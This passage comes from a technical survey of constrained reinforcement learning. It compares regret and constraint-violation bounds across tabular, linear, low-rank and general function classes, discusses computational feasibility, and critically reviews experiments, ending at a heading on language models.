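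and considers only mixtures for which this value is within the budget. It remains optimistic about reward. As long as the true cost functions are in their confidence sets, every mixture it plays respects the budget.

At the start, however, the agent may not have enough data to show that any policy is safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore give it a policy that is strictly within the budget, along with that policy's expected cost. Their tabular algorithm plays this policy until the policy's highest plausible cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. It then solves a linear programme with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. With high probability the algorithm never exceeds the budget, and its regret is of order $\sqrt K/\xi$.

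A pessimistic agent can still learn about risky policies by mixing them with the safe one. Suppose the robot knows that the slow route has an expected cost of 0.1, but its data don't yet rule out a near-collision on every fast trip. If it takes the fast route with probability $q$, its highest plausible cost is $0.1(1-q)+q$, which stays within the limit of 0.3 for $q\le 2/9$. The robot can take the fast route on about 22% of its trips from the beginning, and its true expected cost is then only 0.19. As more data bring the fast route's highest plausible cost down towards 0.5, $q$ can rise towards its optimal value of one half.

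The agent also needs an incentive to use this freedom. Pessimism may exclude the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so an optimistic estimate of the reward no longer ensures that the agent's choice scores at least as high as $\pi^*$. Adding a bonus for uncertainty about cost fixes this.

Let $w^*$ and $w_s$ be the gaps between the highest and lowest plausible cost of $\pi^*$ and of the safe policy. A mixture that plays $\pi^*$ with probability $q$ is certain to meet the budget if

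$$q\;\le\;\frac{\xi-w_s}{\xi-w_s+w^*}.$$

At the largest such $q$, the mixture earns at most $H(1-q)=Hw^*/(\xi-w_s+w^*)$ less than $\pi^*$. Now add $2H/\xi$ times its cost gap to every policy's score. If $w_s$ is at most $\xi/2$, the mixture gains at least

$$\frac{2H}{\xi}\,q\,w^*\;\ge\;\frac{Hw^*}{\xi-w_s+w^*},$$

which covers the whole loss. The agent's choice must therefore score at least as high as the true value of $\pi^*$. The bonuses of the policies it plays add up to order $\sqrt K/\xi$, because the gaps shrink as it collects data.

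Kitamura and colleagues turn this argument into an efficient algorithm for linear CMDPs, the first with sublinear regret and no violation in any episode. The agent plays the safe policy only when it is too uncertain about that policy's cost, rather than for a fixed block of episodes at the start. The number of episodes in which it plays the safe policy grows only logarithmically with $K$. In all other episodes, it chooses actions by a softmax that combines optimistic rewards with pessimistic costs, and it finds the weight on cost by bisection. The running time does not depend on the number of states.

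Kitamura and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{m^5H^8K}/\xi$. This is $mH^2/\xi$ times the bound of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, or 1,000 times for ten features, ten steps and a margin of 1. Kitamura and colleagues note that every known algorithm with zero violation has a regret bound in which $1/\xi$ multiplies $\sqrt K$, and that nobody knows whether this factor is necessary.

For a general value class and a finite $\Pi$, the functions with the highest and the lowest plausible cost both belong to the confidence set. The Bellman residual argument therefore bounds the sum of the gaps and limits how often the safe policy's cost can be too uncertain. The regret should then be of order $\sqrt K/\xi$, as in the linear case. The efficient search does not extend to this setting, because it relies on formulas for linear estimates.

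Without completeness, the agent may remain too cautious and lose reward, but it still stays within the budget. If realizability fails, the true cost may be higher than every value in the set, and the agent may then exceed the budget in episode after episode while its estimates show no violation.

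## Which results exist for which models, and how close are they to optimal?

Most theorems on constrained learning assume more structure than a general value class requires. In a tabular model, the agent can count every transition. In a *linear mixture* model, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of $m$ known transition functions, and the agent has to learn the weights. In a linear model, the transition probabilities are linear in $m$ known features of the state and action. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) point out in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that neither of the last two models contains the other, and they classify the 2020 result of Ding and colleagues as a linear mixture result.

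A *low-rank* model has the same form as a linear one, but the agent does not know the features. In a *kernelised nonlinear regulator*, which models machines that move continuously, the next state is $W^*\phi(s,a)$ plus Gaussian noise, with known features $\phi$ and an unknown matrix $W^*$.

The table lists online bounds for these models, omitting logarithmic factors. It includes DOPE, a tabular algorithm that Bura and colleagues proposed in 2022 for agents that start with a safe policy. The rates for Efroni, Bura and Ding come from a comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

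| Model | Source | Regret | Violation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | $\sqrt{S^3AH^4K}$ | Same order, strong | A linear programme in every episode |
| Tabular | Bura and colleagues, 2022 | $\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}/\xi$ | Zero | Known safe policy and its cost |
| Tabular | Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\xi$ | Order $\sqrt K$, strong | Known margin |
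| Linear mixture | Ding and colleagues, 2020 | $\sqrt{m^2H^6K}$ | Same order, weak | Slater's condition |
| Linear mixture | *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm*, 2026 | $\sqrt{m^2H^3K}$ | Same order, weak | Known costs, many features |
| Linear | Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$ | Same order, strong | Very costly search in each episode |
| Linear | Kitamura and colleagues, 2025 | $\sqrt{m^5H^8K}/\xi$ | Zero | Known safe policy |
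| Low-rank | Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024 | $\sqrt{m^2AHK}$ | Same order, weak | Planning oracle; bound is for returned policies |
| Low-rank | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | $\sqrt K$ returned, $K^{3/4}$ executed | Same orders, weak | Sampling oracle, Slater's condition |
| Nonlinear regulator | Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024 | $mH\sqrt K$ | Same order, weak | Planning oracle, Slater's condition |

The papers scale rewards differently, so the powers of $K$ are easier to compare across models than the powers of $H$. Within the linear mixture model, reducing $H^6$ to $H^3$ under the square root makes the bound about 32 times smaller when $H = 10$.

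### Objectives that are not sums

In *Double Duality*, Li, Liu and colleagues propose Variational Primal-Dual Policy Optimization, an algorithm that also handles goals no reward function can express. Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants the share $x$ of fast trips to be as close as possible to 0.4. The penalty is $|x-0.4|$, which costs on individual trips cannot reproduce because their expected total is linear in $x$.

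Fenchel duality writes a convex function as the maximum of a family of straight lines. In this case,

$$|x-0.4|=\max_{-1\le\alpha\le1}\alpha\,(x-0.4).$$

For a fixed $\alpha$, the robot receives an ordinary penalty of $\alpha$ for each fast trip. The algorithm raises $\alpha$ if the robot takes the fast route too often and lowers it if the robot takes it too rarely. $\alpha$ can become negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

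In general, the objective $f$ and the constraint $g\le0$ are convex functions of $\Psi^\pi$, the expected feature vectors under policy $\pi$. Lagrangian duality adds the constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier, and Fenchel duality replaces both functions with linear ones. Once all the dual variables are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. An ordinary CMDP is the special case in which $f$ and $g$ are linear.

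In each episode the agent takes one gradient step on the dual variables, using the feature vectors that its estimated model predicts. It then updates a confidence set of transition models and picks the pair of model and policy with the lowest combined cost. This joint choice is NP-hard in general, so Li, Liu and colleagues assume an oracle that makes it. Their proof follows the same steps as the one for general value classes, with the model's prediction errors in place of the errors in estimated values. The cap on the dual variables multiplies a term in the regret bound but does not appear in the violation bound.

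Their regret compares $f$ at the average feature vector with the optimum, so good and bad episodes can offset each other here too. For example, a robot that always took the fast route for the first 40% of the run and never afterwards would have no regret.

### Returned and executed policies

When the features are unknown, the agent has to try actions that its current policy would avoid, or it may never discover which features matter. Li, Liu and colleagues' agent follows its policy up to some step and then takes a random action, so the policies in their low-rank theorem are not the ones that collect the data. The theorem guarantees that the mixture returned at the end is good, but it doesn't count the mistakes the agent makes when it acts randomly.

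Zhou and colleagues' algorithm distinguishes the *returned* policy from the *executed* policy, which is the returned policy with random actions mixed in. In round $k$, the agent starts from a state that its previous returned policy would visit and takes three actions in a row, drawing each from that policy with probability $1-\varepsilon_k$ and uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon_k=k^{-p}$. The algorithm then fits the features to all recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and constraint signals, and returns the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier.

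For returned policies, regret and weak violation are of order $K^{1/2+p}$. Executing the random actions adds a term of order $K^{1-p}$. At $p=0$ the returned policies reach the $\sqrt K$ rate, but the agent takes purely random actions for the whole run, so the bound for executed policies is linear in $K$. The two exponents are equal at $p=1/4$, which gives a bound of order $K^{3/4}$ for executed policies. Zhou and colleagues note that the difference between returned and executed policies matters for a robot, whose collisions during exploration are real even if its final policy is safe.

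The hidden constants are large. The returned-policy bounds are proportional to $Am^2$ and to the cap on the uncertainty bonus, which is about $\sqrt m$ under the theorem's settings, so their dependence on the number of features is closer to $m^{5/2}$ than to the $m^2$ in the paper's comparison table. The regret bound, unlike the violation bound, also contains $1/\xi$.

The algorithm also relies on a sampling oracle that supplies the starting states. The agent can imitate the oracle by resetting the environment and following its policy for a random number of steps. With discount factor $\gamma$, this takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. For $\gamma=0.99$, each round then uses about 103 transitions, and the bounds do not count what happens during the first hundred. Even the executed-policy bound covers only the value of the mixed policy, not the whole sampling procedure.

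For strong violation, Zhou and colleagues search over Lagrange multipliers within each round. The agent accepts the first policy whose highest plausible cost is within the budget. If none passes before the multiplier reaches $K^{1/4}$, it uses the last policy it tried. Returned policies then have regret of order $K^{3/4}$ and strong violation of order $\sqrt K/\xi$, plus a constant of order $1/\xi^4$. For executed policies, the best choice, $p=1/8$, gives $K^{7/8}$ for both regret and strong violation. The proof also assumes a positive gap between the scores of competing actions, which may be hard to satisfy near the optimal multiplier, where ties are common.

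Zhou and colleagues know of only one earlier work on low-rank CMDPs, and it does not bound regret. However, the low-rank theorem of Li, Liu and colleagues also covers this model and already gives the $\sqrt K$ rate for returned policies.

Neither paper shows that executed policies must do worse, and the combined algorithm for general classes gives a $\sqrt K$ bound for them. Suppose the agent knows the reward and cost functions and has a finite set $\Phi$ of candidate features that contains the true ones. Let $\mathcal F$ contain every sum of the known reward or cost and a linear function of some candidate features. The backup of any function is then the known reward or cost plus a linear function of the true features, so the class is complete.

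The coverability of a low-rank model is at most $mA$. At each step, we can choose $m$ policies such that every other policy's average feature vector is a combination of theirs with coefficients between $-1$ and 1. The probability of reaching a state next is linear in that vector, so no policy can reach the state with a higher probability than those of the $m$ policies added together. Summing over all states gives at most $m$, and allowing for the choice of action gives $mA$. The estimation error is therefore of order

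$$H^2\sqrt{mAK\big(m+\log(|\Phi||\Pi|)\big)}$$

up to logarithms. This agent collects data only with the policies that the bound counts, and it needs no sampling oracle. It has to search a confidence set for every policy, though, which is much harder than fitting features by maximum likelihood.

### Exploring first and planning afterwards

An operator who cares only about the final policy can separate learning the environment from satisfying the constraint. Miryoosefi and Jin let the agent explore without any reward. In the tabular case, the agent plans with an uncertainty bonus in place of the reward. The bonus for each state-action pair shrinks with the number of visits, and the agent follows the policy with the highest total bonus. It keeps the estimated model from the episode in which the remaining uncertainty was smallest.

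In the second phase, the agent looks for a policy whose vector of expected returns is as close as possible to a target set, such as all vectors that satisfy the budget and reach a given reward. In each round, it picks a direction, plans the best policy for that direction in the learned model, runs the policy for one episode to estimate its distance from the target, and updates the direction with a gradient step. The output is a mixture of all the policies it computed, and a binary search over the required reward finds the optimum. This phase adds only about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

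The procedure finds a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and which exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. This takes about $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a tabular problem with one constraint, and $m^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ for a linear one. The reduction works with any reward-free exploration method, so a method for a general class could be used directly.

The exploration data also remain useful if the operator changes the budget, since only the second phase has to run again. But reward-free exploration gives the agent no incentive to avoid costly states. The delivery robot would keep crossing the busy square until it had collected enough data there, whatever the limit on near-collisions. Miryoosefi and Jin therefore give no regret guarantee.

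### Learning from records alone

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset causes no new harm while learning, but it cannot collect missing data. Results for this setting already cover general value-function classes, and some do not assume Bellman completeness.

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid completeness by not squaring the temporal-difference errors. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate $f$, their method computes

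$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\left|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(s_j,a_j)\Big(f(s_j,a_j)-r(s_j,a_j)-\gamma f(s'_j,\pi)\Big)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal W$ is a class of weight functions. Suppose $\mathcal W$ contains the ratio of how often the optimal policy visits each state and action to how often the data do. Weighted by this ratio, the average over the data estimates the average Bellman residual on the optimal policy's own path.

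The policy learner uses an algorithm such as Hedge over actions. The Lagrange multiplier is zero if the current policy's estimated cost is within the budget and equals a cap otherwise. With Slater's condition, the method needs a number of records proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Without Slater's condition or a suitable weight class, it competes only with policies whose weights are in $\mathcal W$, and it needs a cap of order $1/\varepsilon$ and about $1/\varepsilon^4$ records. The online agent without a known margin also needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, because its regret is of order $K^{3/4}$.

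The main weakness is the data requirement. Setting the Lagrange multiplier requires knowing whether each intermediate policy violates the constraint, so the dataset must cover every policy in the class, including bad ones.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) requires the data to cover only an optimal policy. Its algorithm learns the weights directly, using them to describe visit counts, and never has to evaluate policies that the data don't support. Turning the weights back into a policy is difficult because the division formula for occupancy measures requires the distribution that generated the data, which is usually unknown. A common substitute, imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights, can return a wrong policy with constant probability even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The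 algorithm avoids extracting a policy from the weights by making the policy a separate variable in the optimisation.

They also find that a saddle point of the restricted Lagrangian problem may have a suboptimal policy, even when the classes contain an optimal policy, its visit counts and the optimal value functions for every Lagrange multiplier. This cannot happen under Slater's condition if the value class contains the reward value of every policy, both alone and combined with suitably scaled constraint values. The number of records needed is then of order $(C^*/\varepsilon)^2$, where $C^*$ bounds how many times more often the optimal policy visits any state-action pair than the data do. If dangerous but necessary actions are 50 times rarer in the records than under the optimal policy, the bound requires 2,500 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage.

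### One decision per episode

In a constrained contextual bandit, the environment draws a random state (the context), the agent takes one action, and the episode ends. General function classes are much easier to handle here because there is no next state. The backup of every candidate is the true reward or cost function, so realizability and completeness are the same assumption. The target also doesn't depend on the policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ drops out of the confidence threshold.

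Exploration is also simpler because the agent cannot influence which contexts it sees. The coverability is at most $A$ regardless of the number of contexts, so the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{AK\log|\mathcal F|}$ for any finite class $\mathcal F$, even if its eluder dimension is large.

Slivkins, Sankararaman and Foster (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, show that such an agent can also be practical. It predicts reward and cost by ordinary regression, combines the predictions into a score for each action using the current Lagrange multiplier, and gives lower probability to actions whose scores are further below the best. This replaces the search through confidence sets with a standard supervised learning problem. The replacement is less simple when there are several steps, because each action affects which states the agent sees later.

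### What no algorithm can avoid

Lower bounds on regret for ordinary MDPs also hold for CMDPs whose budget is too large to constrain the agent. Violation is always zero in such problems, so these bounds do not show whether an agent under a tight budget could reduce its regret by overspending.

It can, but only by moving the loss from one measure to the other. Strong duality gives, for the optimal price $\lambda^*$ and the total overrun $U$,

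$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\lambda^*U=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(d(\lambda^*)-L(\pi^k,\lambda^*)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the regret of an agent in an unconstrained MDP with reward $r-\lambda^*c$. If that MDP is hard to learn, the weighted sum must grow like $\sqrt K$, even if the agent is given $\lambda^*$ in advance.

For agents that act in one unbroken run, Singh and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the reward regret and all the cost overruns must grow at least like $\sqrt T$ in the worst case. Their upper bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, so it does not match this lower bound. They also modify their algorithm so that an operator can choose in advance how large each cost overrun may be, though tighter limits on some costs can lead to lower reward and larger overruns on the others.

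*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) shows that reducing violation below order $\sqrt K$ can force higher regret. It constructs two problems, each with one state and one constraint. Any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ in the first must have regret of at least order $\sqrt K/\xi$ in the second.

An example with two actions shows where the factor $1/\xi$ comes from. The safe action earns no reward and costs $\xi$ less than the budget. The risky action earns 1, and its expected cost is either exactly the budget or $c/\sqrt K$ above it, for a small constant $c$. The agent cannot reliably tell these two cases apart in $K$ episodes, because its estimate of the cost has an error of about $1/\sqrt K$. If the risky action is over budget, playing it in every episode overspends by $c\sqrt K$ in total, and the agent needs about $c\sqrt K/\xi$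 safe episodes to offset this. Since it cannot reliably distinguish the cases, it must play the safe action about as often when the risky one is within budget, losing one unit of reward each time.

The one-state problems show that algorithms with zero violation need the factor $1/\xi$, a question Kitamura and colleagues left open. Algorithms that may violate the constraint by order $\sqrt K$ do not need it, since the method that solves for the best optimistic mixture in every episode has regret and violation bounds that do not depend on the margin $\xi$. The $1/\xi$ in the regret bound for Hedge comes from the algorithm rather than the problem.

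### The tabular problem is nearly settled

The same contrast appears in the number of episodes that an agent needs to find a good policy. Liu and colleagues consider *relaxed feasibility*, where the returned policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, and *strict feasibility*, where it may not exceed the budget at all. In both cases its reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Up to logarithms, their algorithm needs

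$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes for relaxed feasibility and}\quad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\xi^2}\ \text{for strict feasibility.}$$

The first figure matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, so a constraint that allows small violations makes learning no harder.

The extra factor $H^2/\xi^2$ comes from tightening the budget. Reducing the budget by $\Delta$ can lower the optimal reward by $H\Delta/\xi$. To keep this loss within $\varepsilon$, the agent can tighten the budget by at most $\varepsilon\xi/H$, and it has to estimate cost to that accuracy. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\xi/H$ in the first figure gives the second. With $H=5$ steps and a margin of $\xi=0.1$, strict feasibility takes 2,500 times as many episodes.

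The lower bound that the strict result matches holds for a slightly different problem, in which the agent acts indefinitely with discounted rewards and may sample any state and action. Liu and colleagues compare the two results by treating $H$ as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Proofs of sharp bounds for ordinary MDPs use the fact that the optimal policy is the best one from every state onwards, which fails under a constraint. Liu and colleagues instead plan with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, working backwards from the last step, so that the estimated value of the next step does not depend on the transition estimates for the current one. They also round the multiplier to a grid, which keeps the number of value functions in the proof manageable, and refit the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

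### The remaining gaps for general classes

For a general class, the bounds contain a factor $H^2$, a complexity measure $d$ and the logarithms of $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$. Applied to a table, this is far from optimal. The dimension is about $SA$, the class contributes another $SA$, and the deterministic policies contribute about $SH$, so the estimation error is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{SA\,(SA+SH)\,K}.$$

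With 100 states, two actions and five steps, this is more than 50 times the lower bound of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Closing this gap would cut the number of episodes needed by a factor of over 2,500.

Part of the excess comes from the horizon. The confidence threshold allows for noise as large as $H$ at every step, but the variances of the steps in an episode add up to at most $H^2$, not $H^3$. Liu and colleagues save a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the error by using bonuses based on the estimated variance. The confidence sets for general constrained problems use only the range of the noise, which in a linear model with few policies accounts for the difference between $mH^2\sqrt K$ and the best possible rate, $m\sqrt{H^3K}$.

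The gap is wider for agents that must never exceed the budget. Kitamura and colleagues' bound for linear CMDPs is $m^{3/2}H^{5/2}/\xi$ times that rate. The one-state lower bound accounts only for the $1/\xi$, which leaves a factor of $m^{3/2}H^{5/2}$ unexplained, or 10,000 for ten features and ten steps. The episodes spent on the safe policy add a term that contains $1/\xi^2$ but grows only logarithmically with $K$.

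The role of $d$ is the least understood. No lower bound of order $\sqrt d$ can hold for every class with Bellman eluder dimension $d$, because the robot that sees irrelevant clouds learns quickly although its dimension is huge. Coverability gives a better upper bound in that example, but it can be much too large in others. In a linear model, coverability can be of order $mA$, where the number of actions $A$ may be infinite, while the regret depends only on $m$.

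## Can these algorithms be run, and what have experiments shown?

The bounds for general classes limit the number of episodes an agent needs, but they don't cover the computing time between episodes. In the combined algorithm, the agent must find the highest reward value and the lowest cost value in a confidence set for every policy in $\Pi$. In the earlier example with a million candidate functions and 1,000 policies, the agent decides whether a candidate belongs to a policy's set by comparing its loss with the losses of up to a million helper functions. A complete check takes up to $10^{15}$ comparisons for each step and signal, and the agent must repeat it before every episode. The time for an exhaustive search is proportional to $|\mathcal F|^2|\Pi|$, even though the confidence threshold contains only the logarithm of $|\mathcal F|$, which is about 14 in this example.

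If $\mathcal F$ is a set of neural networks, the agent cannot list the candidates. It would have to adjust a network's weights to raise the value at the starting state while keeping the excess loss below the threshold. This problem is not convex, so a gradient method may stop at a local maximum. If the value there is lower than the policy's true value, the score is no longer optimistic and the first step of the regret proof fails.

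The size of the policy class is a second obstacle, because Hedge keeps one weight per policy. With 100 states, two actions and five steps, there are $2^{500}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{150}$. The regret bound contains only the logarithm of this number, about 347, but no computer could store that many weights. NORA avoids this problem by running Hedge over actions, but it still maximises over a confidence set, and Tan and colleagues describe it as computationally inefficient in general.

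Planning can be hard even in small tabular problems. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* notes that an earlier tabular algorithm with $\sqrt T$ bounds had to limit the span of its value functions, which made its planning problem nonconvex. No efficient method for solving that problem is known.

### What linear structure makes easy

For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a linear class, the search has a simple solution. Write a candidate as $f_h=\phi^\top w_h$, and let $M_h$ be the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the recorded state-action pairs at step $h$, which we assume is invertible. The excess loss is then

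$$(w_h-\hat w_h)^\top M_h\,(w_h-\hat w_h),$$

where $\hat w_h$ is the least-squares fit to the targets computed from $w_{h+1}$. Because $\hat w_h$ is a linear function of $w_{h+1}$ plus a constant, the confidence set is convex. If we ignore the requirement that values lie between 0 and $H$, its highest value is

$$\overline V_r(\pi)=\hat V_r(\pi)+\sqrt\beta\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\hat x_h^\top M_h^{-1}\hat x_h}.$$

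Here $\hat V_r(\pi)$ is the ordinary least-squares estimate, and $\hat x_h$ is the estimated average feature vector under $\pi$ at step $h$. The lowest cost value is the cost estimate minus the same sum. This replaces the search with a regression plus a bonus, which is large when the policy leads to feature directions that the data cover poorly.

The agent still has to avoid listing all policies. Ghosh and colleagues' method does this in linear MDPs by adding a bonus at every step and computing softmax probabilities only in the states the agent visits, and it keeps the $\sqrt K$ rate.

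When the features are unknown, the theory again relies on idealised steps, as the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues assumes an exact maximum-likelihood fit and exact planning. Another way of learning the features would preserve the bound if its predictions were accurate on all three streams of data the agent collects, but a likelihood close to the maximum does not by itself ensure that accuracy. Planning errors add up over the episodes and enter the bound directly.

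### Substitutes for the search

For neural networks, Tan and colleagues suggest several ways to imitate optimism. The agent could add a bonus computed from a linear model, or count visits to similar states. It could also act on a randomly perturbed value function, which practitioners often implement with an ensemble of networks. These are proposals for future work, and NORA's regret bound does not cover them, because a heuristic does not guarantee the optimism that the proof requires.

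Rare critic updates reduce memory use, a benefit that does not depend on the proof. DOUHUA has to store every past critic, whereas NORA stores only the latest one and multiplies it by the number of episodes since the last reset.

An agent can use recorded data instead of optimism and keep the guarantee. Tan and colleagues give the agent a dataset that covers the path of the optimal policy and fit the critic by ordinary regression, working backwards from the last step. This adds a term proportional to $K\sqrt{c^*/N}$ to the regret, where $N$ is the number of offline samples and $c^*$ measures how poorly they cover that path. The total regret stays of order $\sqrt K$ if $N$ grows in proportion to $K$. For $c^*=50$ and a sequential extrapolation coefficient of 10, the new term equals the usual estimation error when $N$ is five times the number of online episodes.

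Their theorem is for unconstrained problems. The combined proof for CMDPs uses optimism only to ensure that the best mixture $p^*$ has a high enough score, so data that cover $p^*$ should be able to replace optimism for both reward and cost.

Natural policy gradients are the other common substitute, because for softmax policies they coincide with Hedge over actions. In *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026) combine them with a Lagrange multiplier updated during learning and a multi-layer neural network critic. They prove that the reward gap and the constraint violation both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$ for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four times at the usual rate of $T^{-1/2}$. These are the first such guarantees for CMDPs with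 general policy classes and multi-layer critics.

The proof relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates a very wide network during training by a linear model with fixed features. The rates also hold only up to the approximation errors of the policy and critic classes, which longer training does not remove. A constant error per step accumulates linearly in $T$. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* notes this problem in earlier results for general policy classes.

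### Tests with tables and linear models

None of the experiments described here runs the search over a general confidence set. The closest is a test by Tan and colleagues on an unconstrained version of Tetris with linear structure. They replaced the search with bonuses and compared DOUHUA and NORA with LSVI-UCB, a standard method for linear MDPs that combines least squares, bonuses and greedy actions. Over 30 trials, DOUHUA did better than LSVI-UCB and NORA did slightly worse, though NORA eventually caught up in reward per episode. Tan and colleagues conclude from the regret curves that NORA achieves the $\sqrt K$ rate. The test conditions are favourable to DOUHUA because its critics are linear and have no cut-off, so the policy class does not grow.

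Zhou and colleagues tested their algorithm on a constrained job-scheduling problem. A queue holds up to nine jobs, and in each of ten steps the agent either waits or submits jobs. A submission clears two jobs with probability 0.8 and one job with probability 0.1. Submitting lowers the reward by 0.9 during four busy steps and by 0.2 during the others. The constraint is that the agent must clear at least four jobs per episode on average.

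If the queue starts full, the best policy needs about 2.4 submissions, all outside the busy steps, because each submission clears 1.7 jobs on average. This policy earns about 9.5, while one that never submits earns 10 and clears nothing. An algorithm that ignores the constraint should therefore have lower regret but a large violation.

In the experiment, the constrained algorithm had higher regret and much lower constraint violation than REP-UCB, which learns features in a similar way but does not penalize cost. On both measures, it came close to a linear method that was given the features in advance. The experiment was a single run, and Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about rates. The problem had only ten states and two actions, small enough for a tabular method, so the test shows that the algorithm's parts work together but not that the algorithm scales.

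Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME, which tightens the budget by a shrinking margin, on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. They ran it for 80,000 episodes with five random seeds. They compared it with Efroni and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm and with UOpt-RPGPD, an earlier method whose last policy also converges.

Their test problems have an unusual structure. The constraint signal is 1 minus the reward and must stay above a threshold, so in terms of costs, the cost equals the reward. The agent has to earn as much as possible without earning more than $b$. If its policy earns less than $b$, it has regret, and if it earns more, it violates the constraint, but it can never do both in the same episode. At a price of 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian value,

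$$V^\pi_r-(V^\pi_r-b)=b,$$

so the price gives the agent no guidance at the optimum. This makes the problems a severe test for oscillation. They are a weaker test of how well an agent trades reward against a separate kind of harm.

When the threshold varied randomly between episodes, FlexDOME's violation stayed near zero, while both baselines oscillated and their strong violation kept growing. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME again had the lowest violation but slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back.

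These results support the theory qualitatively, but the tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the exploration bonus by $10^{-3}$ and the safety margin by $10^{-5}$ because the theoretical values are too conservative. The proof also sets aside an initial phase in which the margin may be too large for any policy to satisfy the tightened constraint. With five steps per episode, this phase lasts about 20 million episodes even if the formula's other constants are only 1, far longer than the whole experiment.

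*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* reports a test of its algorithm on a chain of eight states with two actions. In the early states, the action that works against the constraint earns more reward. The test lasted 32,000 steps, with ten trials and four baselines.

| Method | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| State augmentation | Sublinear | Sublinear |
| Primal-dual method of Yu and colleagues | Higher | Higher |
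| Efficient primal-dual method of Ghosh and colleagues | Not the main failure | Linear |
| Linear programme in every block | Negative | Linear |

The fourth baseline was a random policy. The linear programme's regret is negative because the agent violates the constraint. To allow for planning in short blocks, the programme relaxes the constraint by a fixed amount in each block. The blocks had only seven steps, so the agent could exceed the original limit by that amount repeatedly.

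The curves in this test are consistent with $\sqrt T$ growth but do not establish it. Between steps 16,000 and 32,000, a quantity of order $\sqrt T$ grows by 41% and one of order $T^{2/3}$ by 59%, a difference that is hard to see on a plot. The agent also received the margin and the spans, which the experimenters computed from the true model.

The experimenters used a smaller bonus than the theorem requires. They left out a constant and a logarithmic factor, which together would make the bonus about six times as large at $\delta=0.05$. In a separate test with three trials per setting, they multiplied their bonus by factors from 0.1 to 10. They report sublinear regret and violation for all factors up to 1, but not for 3 or 10. The test therefore does not confirm sublinear growth within 32,000 steps for a bonus as large as the theorem's.

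### Tests with neural networks

Zhou and colleagues also built a neural version of their algorithm for Safety Gym, a benchmark where simulated robots move to a goal or push an object while avoiding hazards. This version replaces the maximum-likelihood fit with an objective that can be trained on small batches of data, and it adjusts the penalty weight on cost after each episode according to the observed cost. The baseline uses the same training method but takes the raw state and action as input instead of learned features. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds after a million steps.

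| Task | Return, raw | Return, learned | Cost, raw | Cost, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 ± 0.58 | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 27.85 ± 18.99 | 16.45 ± 12.69 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 ± 0.60 | −0.17 ± 0.12 | 32.17 ± 14.66 | 12.13 ± 6.95 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 ± 0.71 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 13.00 ± 8.17 | 10.90 ± 3.85 |

The learned features clearly improved returns, although all returns remained negative. The evidence about cost is weaker because the difference on PointPush2 is smaller than either standard deviation, and the paper reports only completed runs with positive results. The results also include no cost budget, so they do not show whether the final policies satisfied the constraint.

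This experiment measures only the final policy, not the costs incurred during training, so it doesn't test a regret rate. It also doesn't test the exploration method, because the agent's training objective contains no uncertainty bonus. The objective uses the lower of two estimates for both reward and cost, which makes the agent optimistic about cost, as in the theory, but pessimistic about reward.

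Tan and colleagues tested their approach with recorded data on a task, again without a constraint, in which a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. They compared two neural versions with Cal-QL, an established method for combining recorded and new data. The version related to NORA did better than Cal-QL, and the one related to DOUHUA did slightly worse. The better version leaves out the policy resets that the proof requires and picks the best of ten sampled actions, a form of optimism that takes little computation. The result suggests that the design is competitive, but it does not test the $\sqrt K$ bound.

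### Training language models under a constraint

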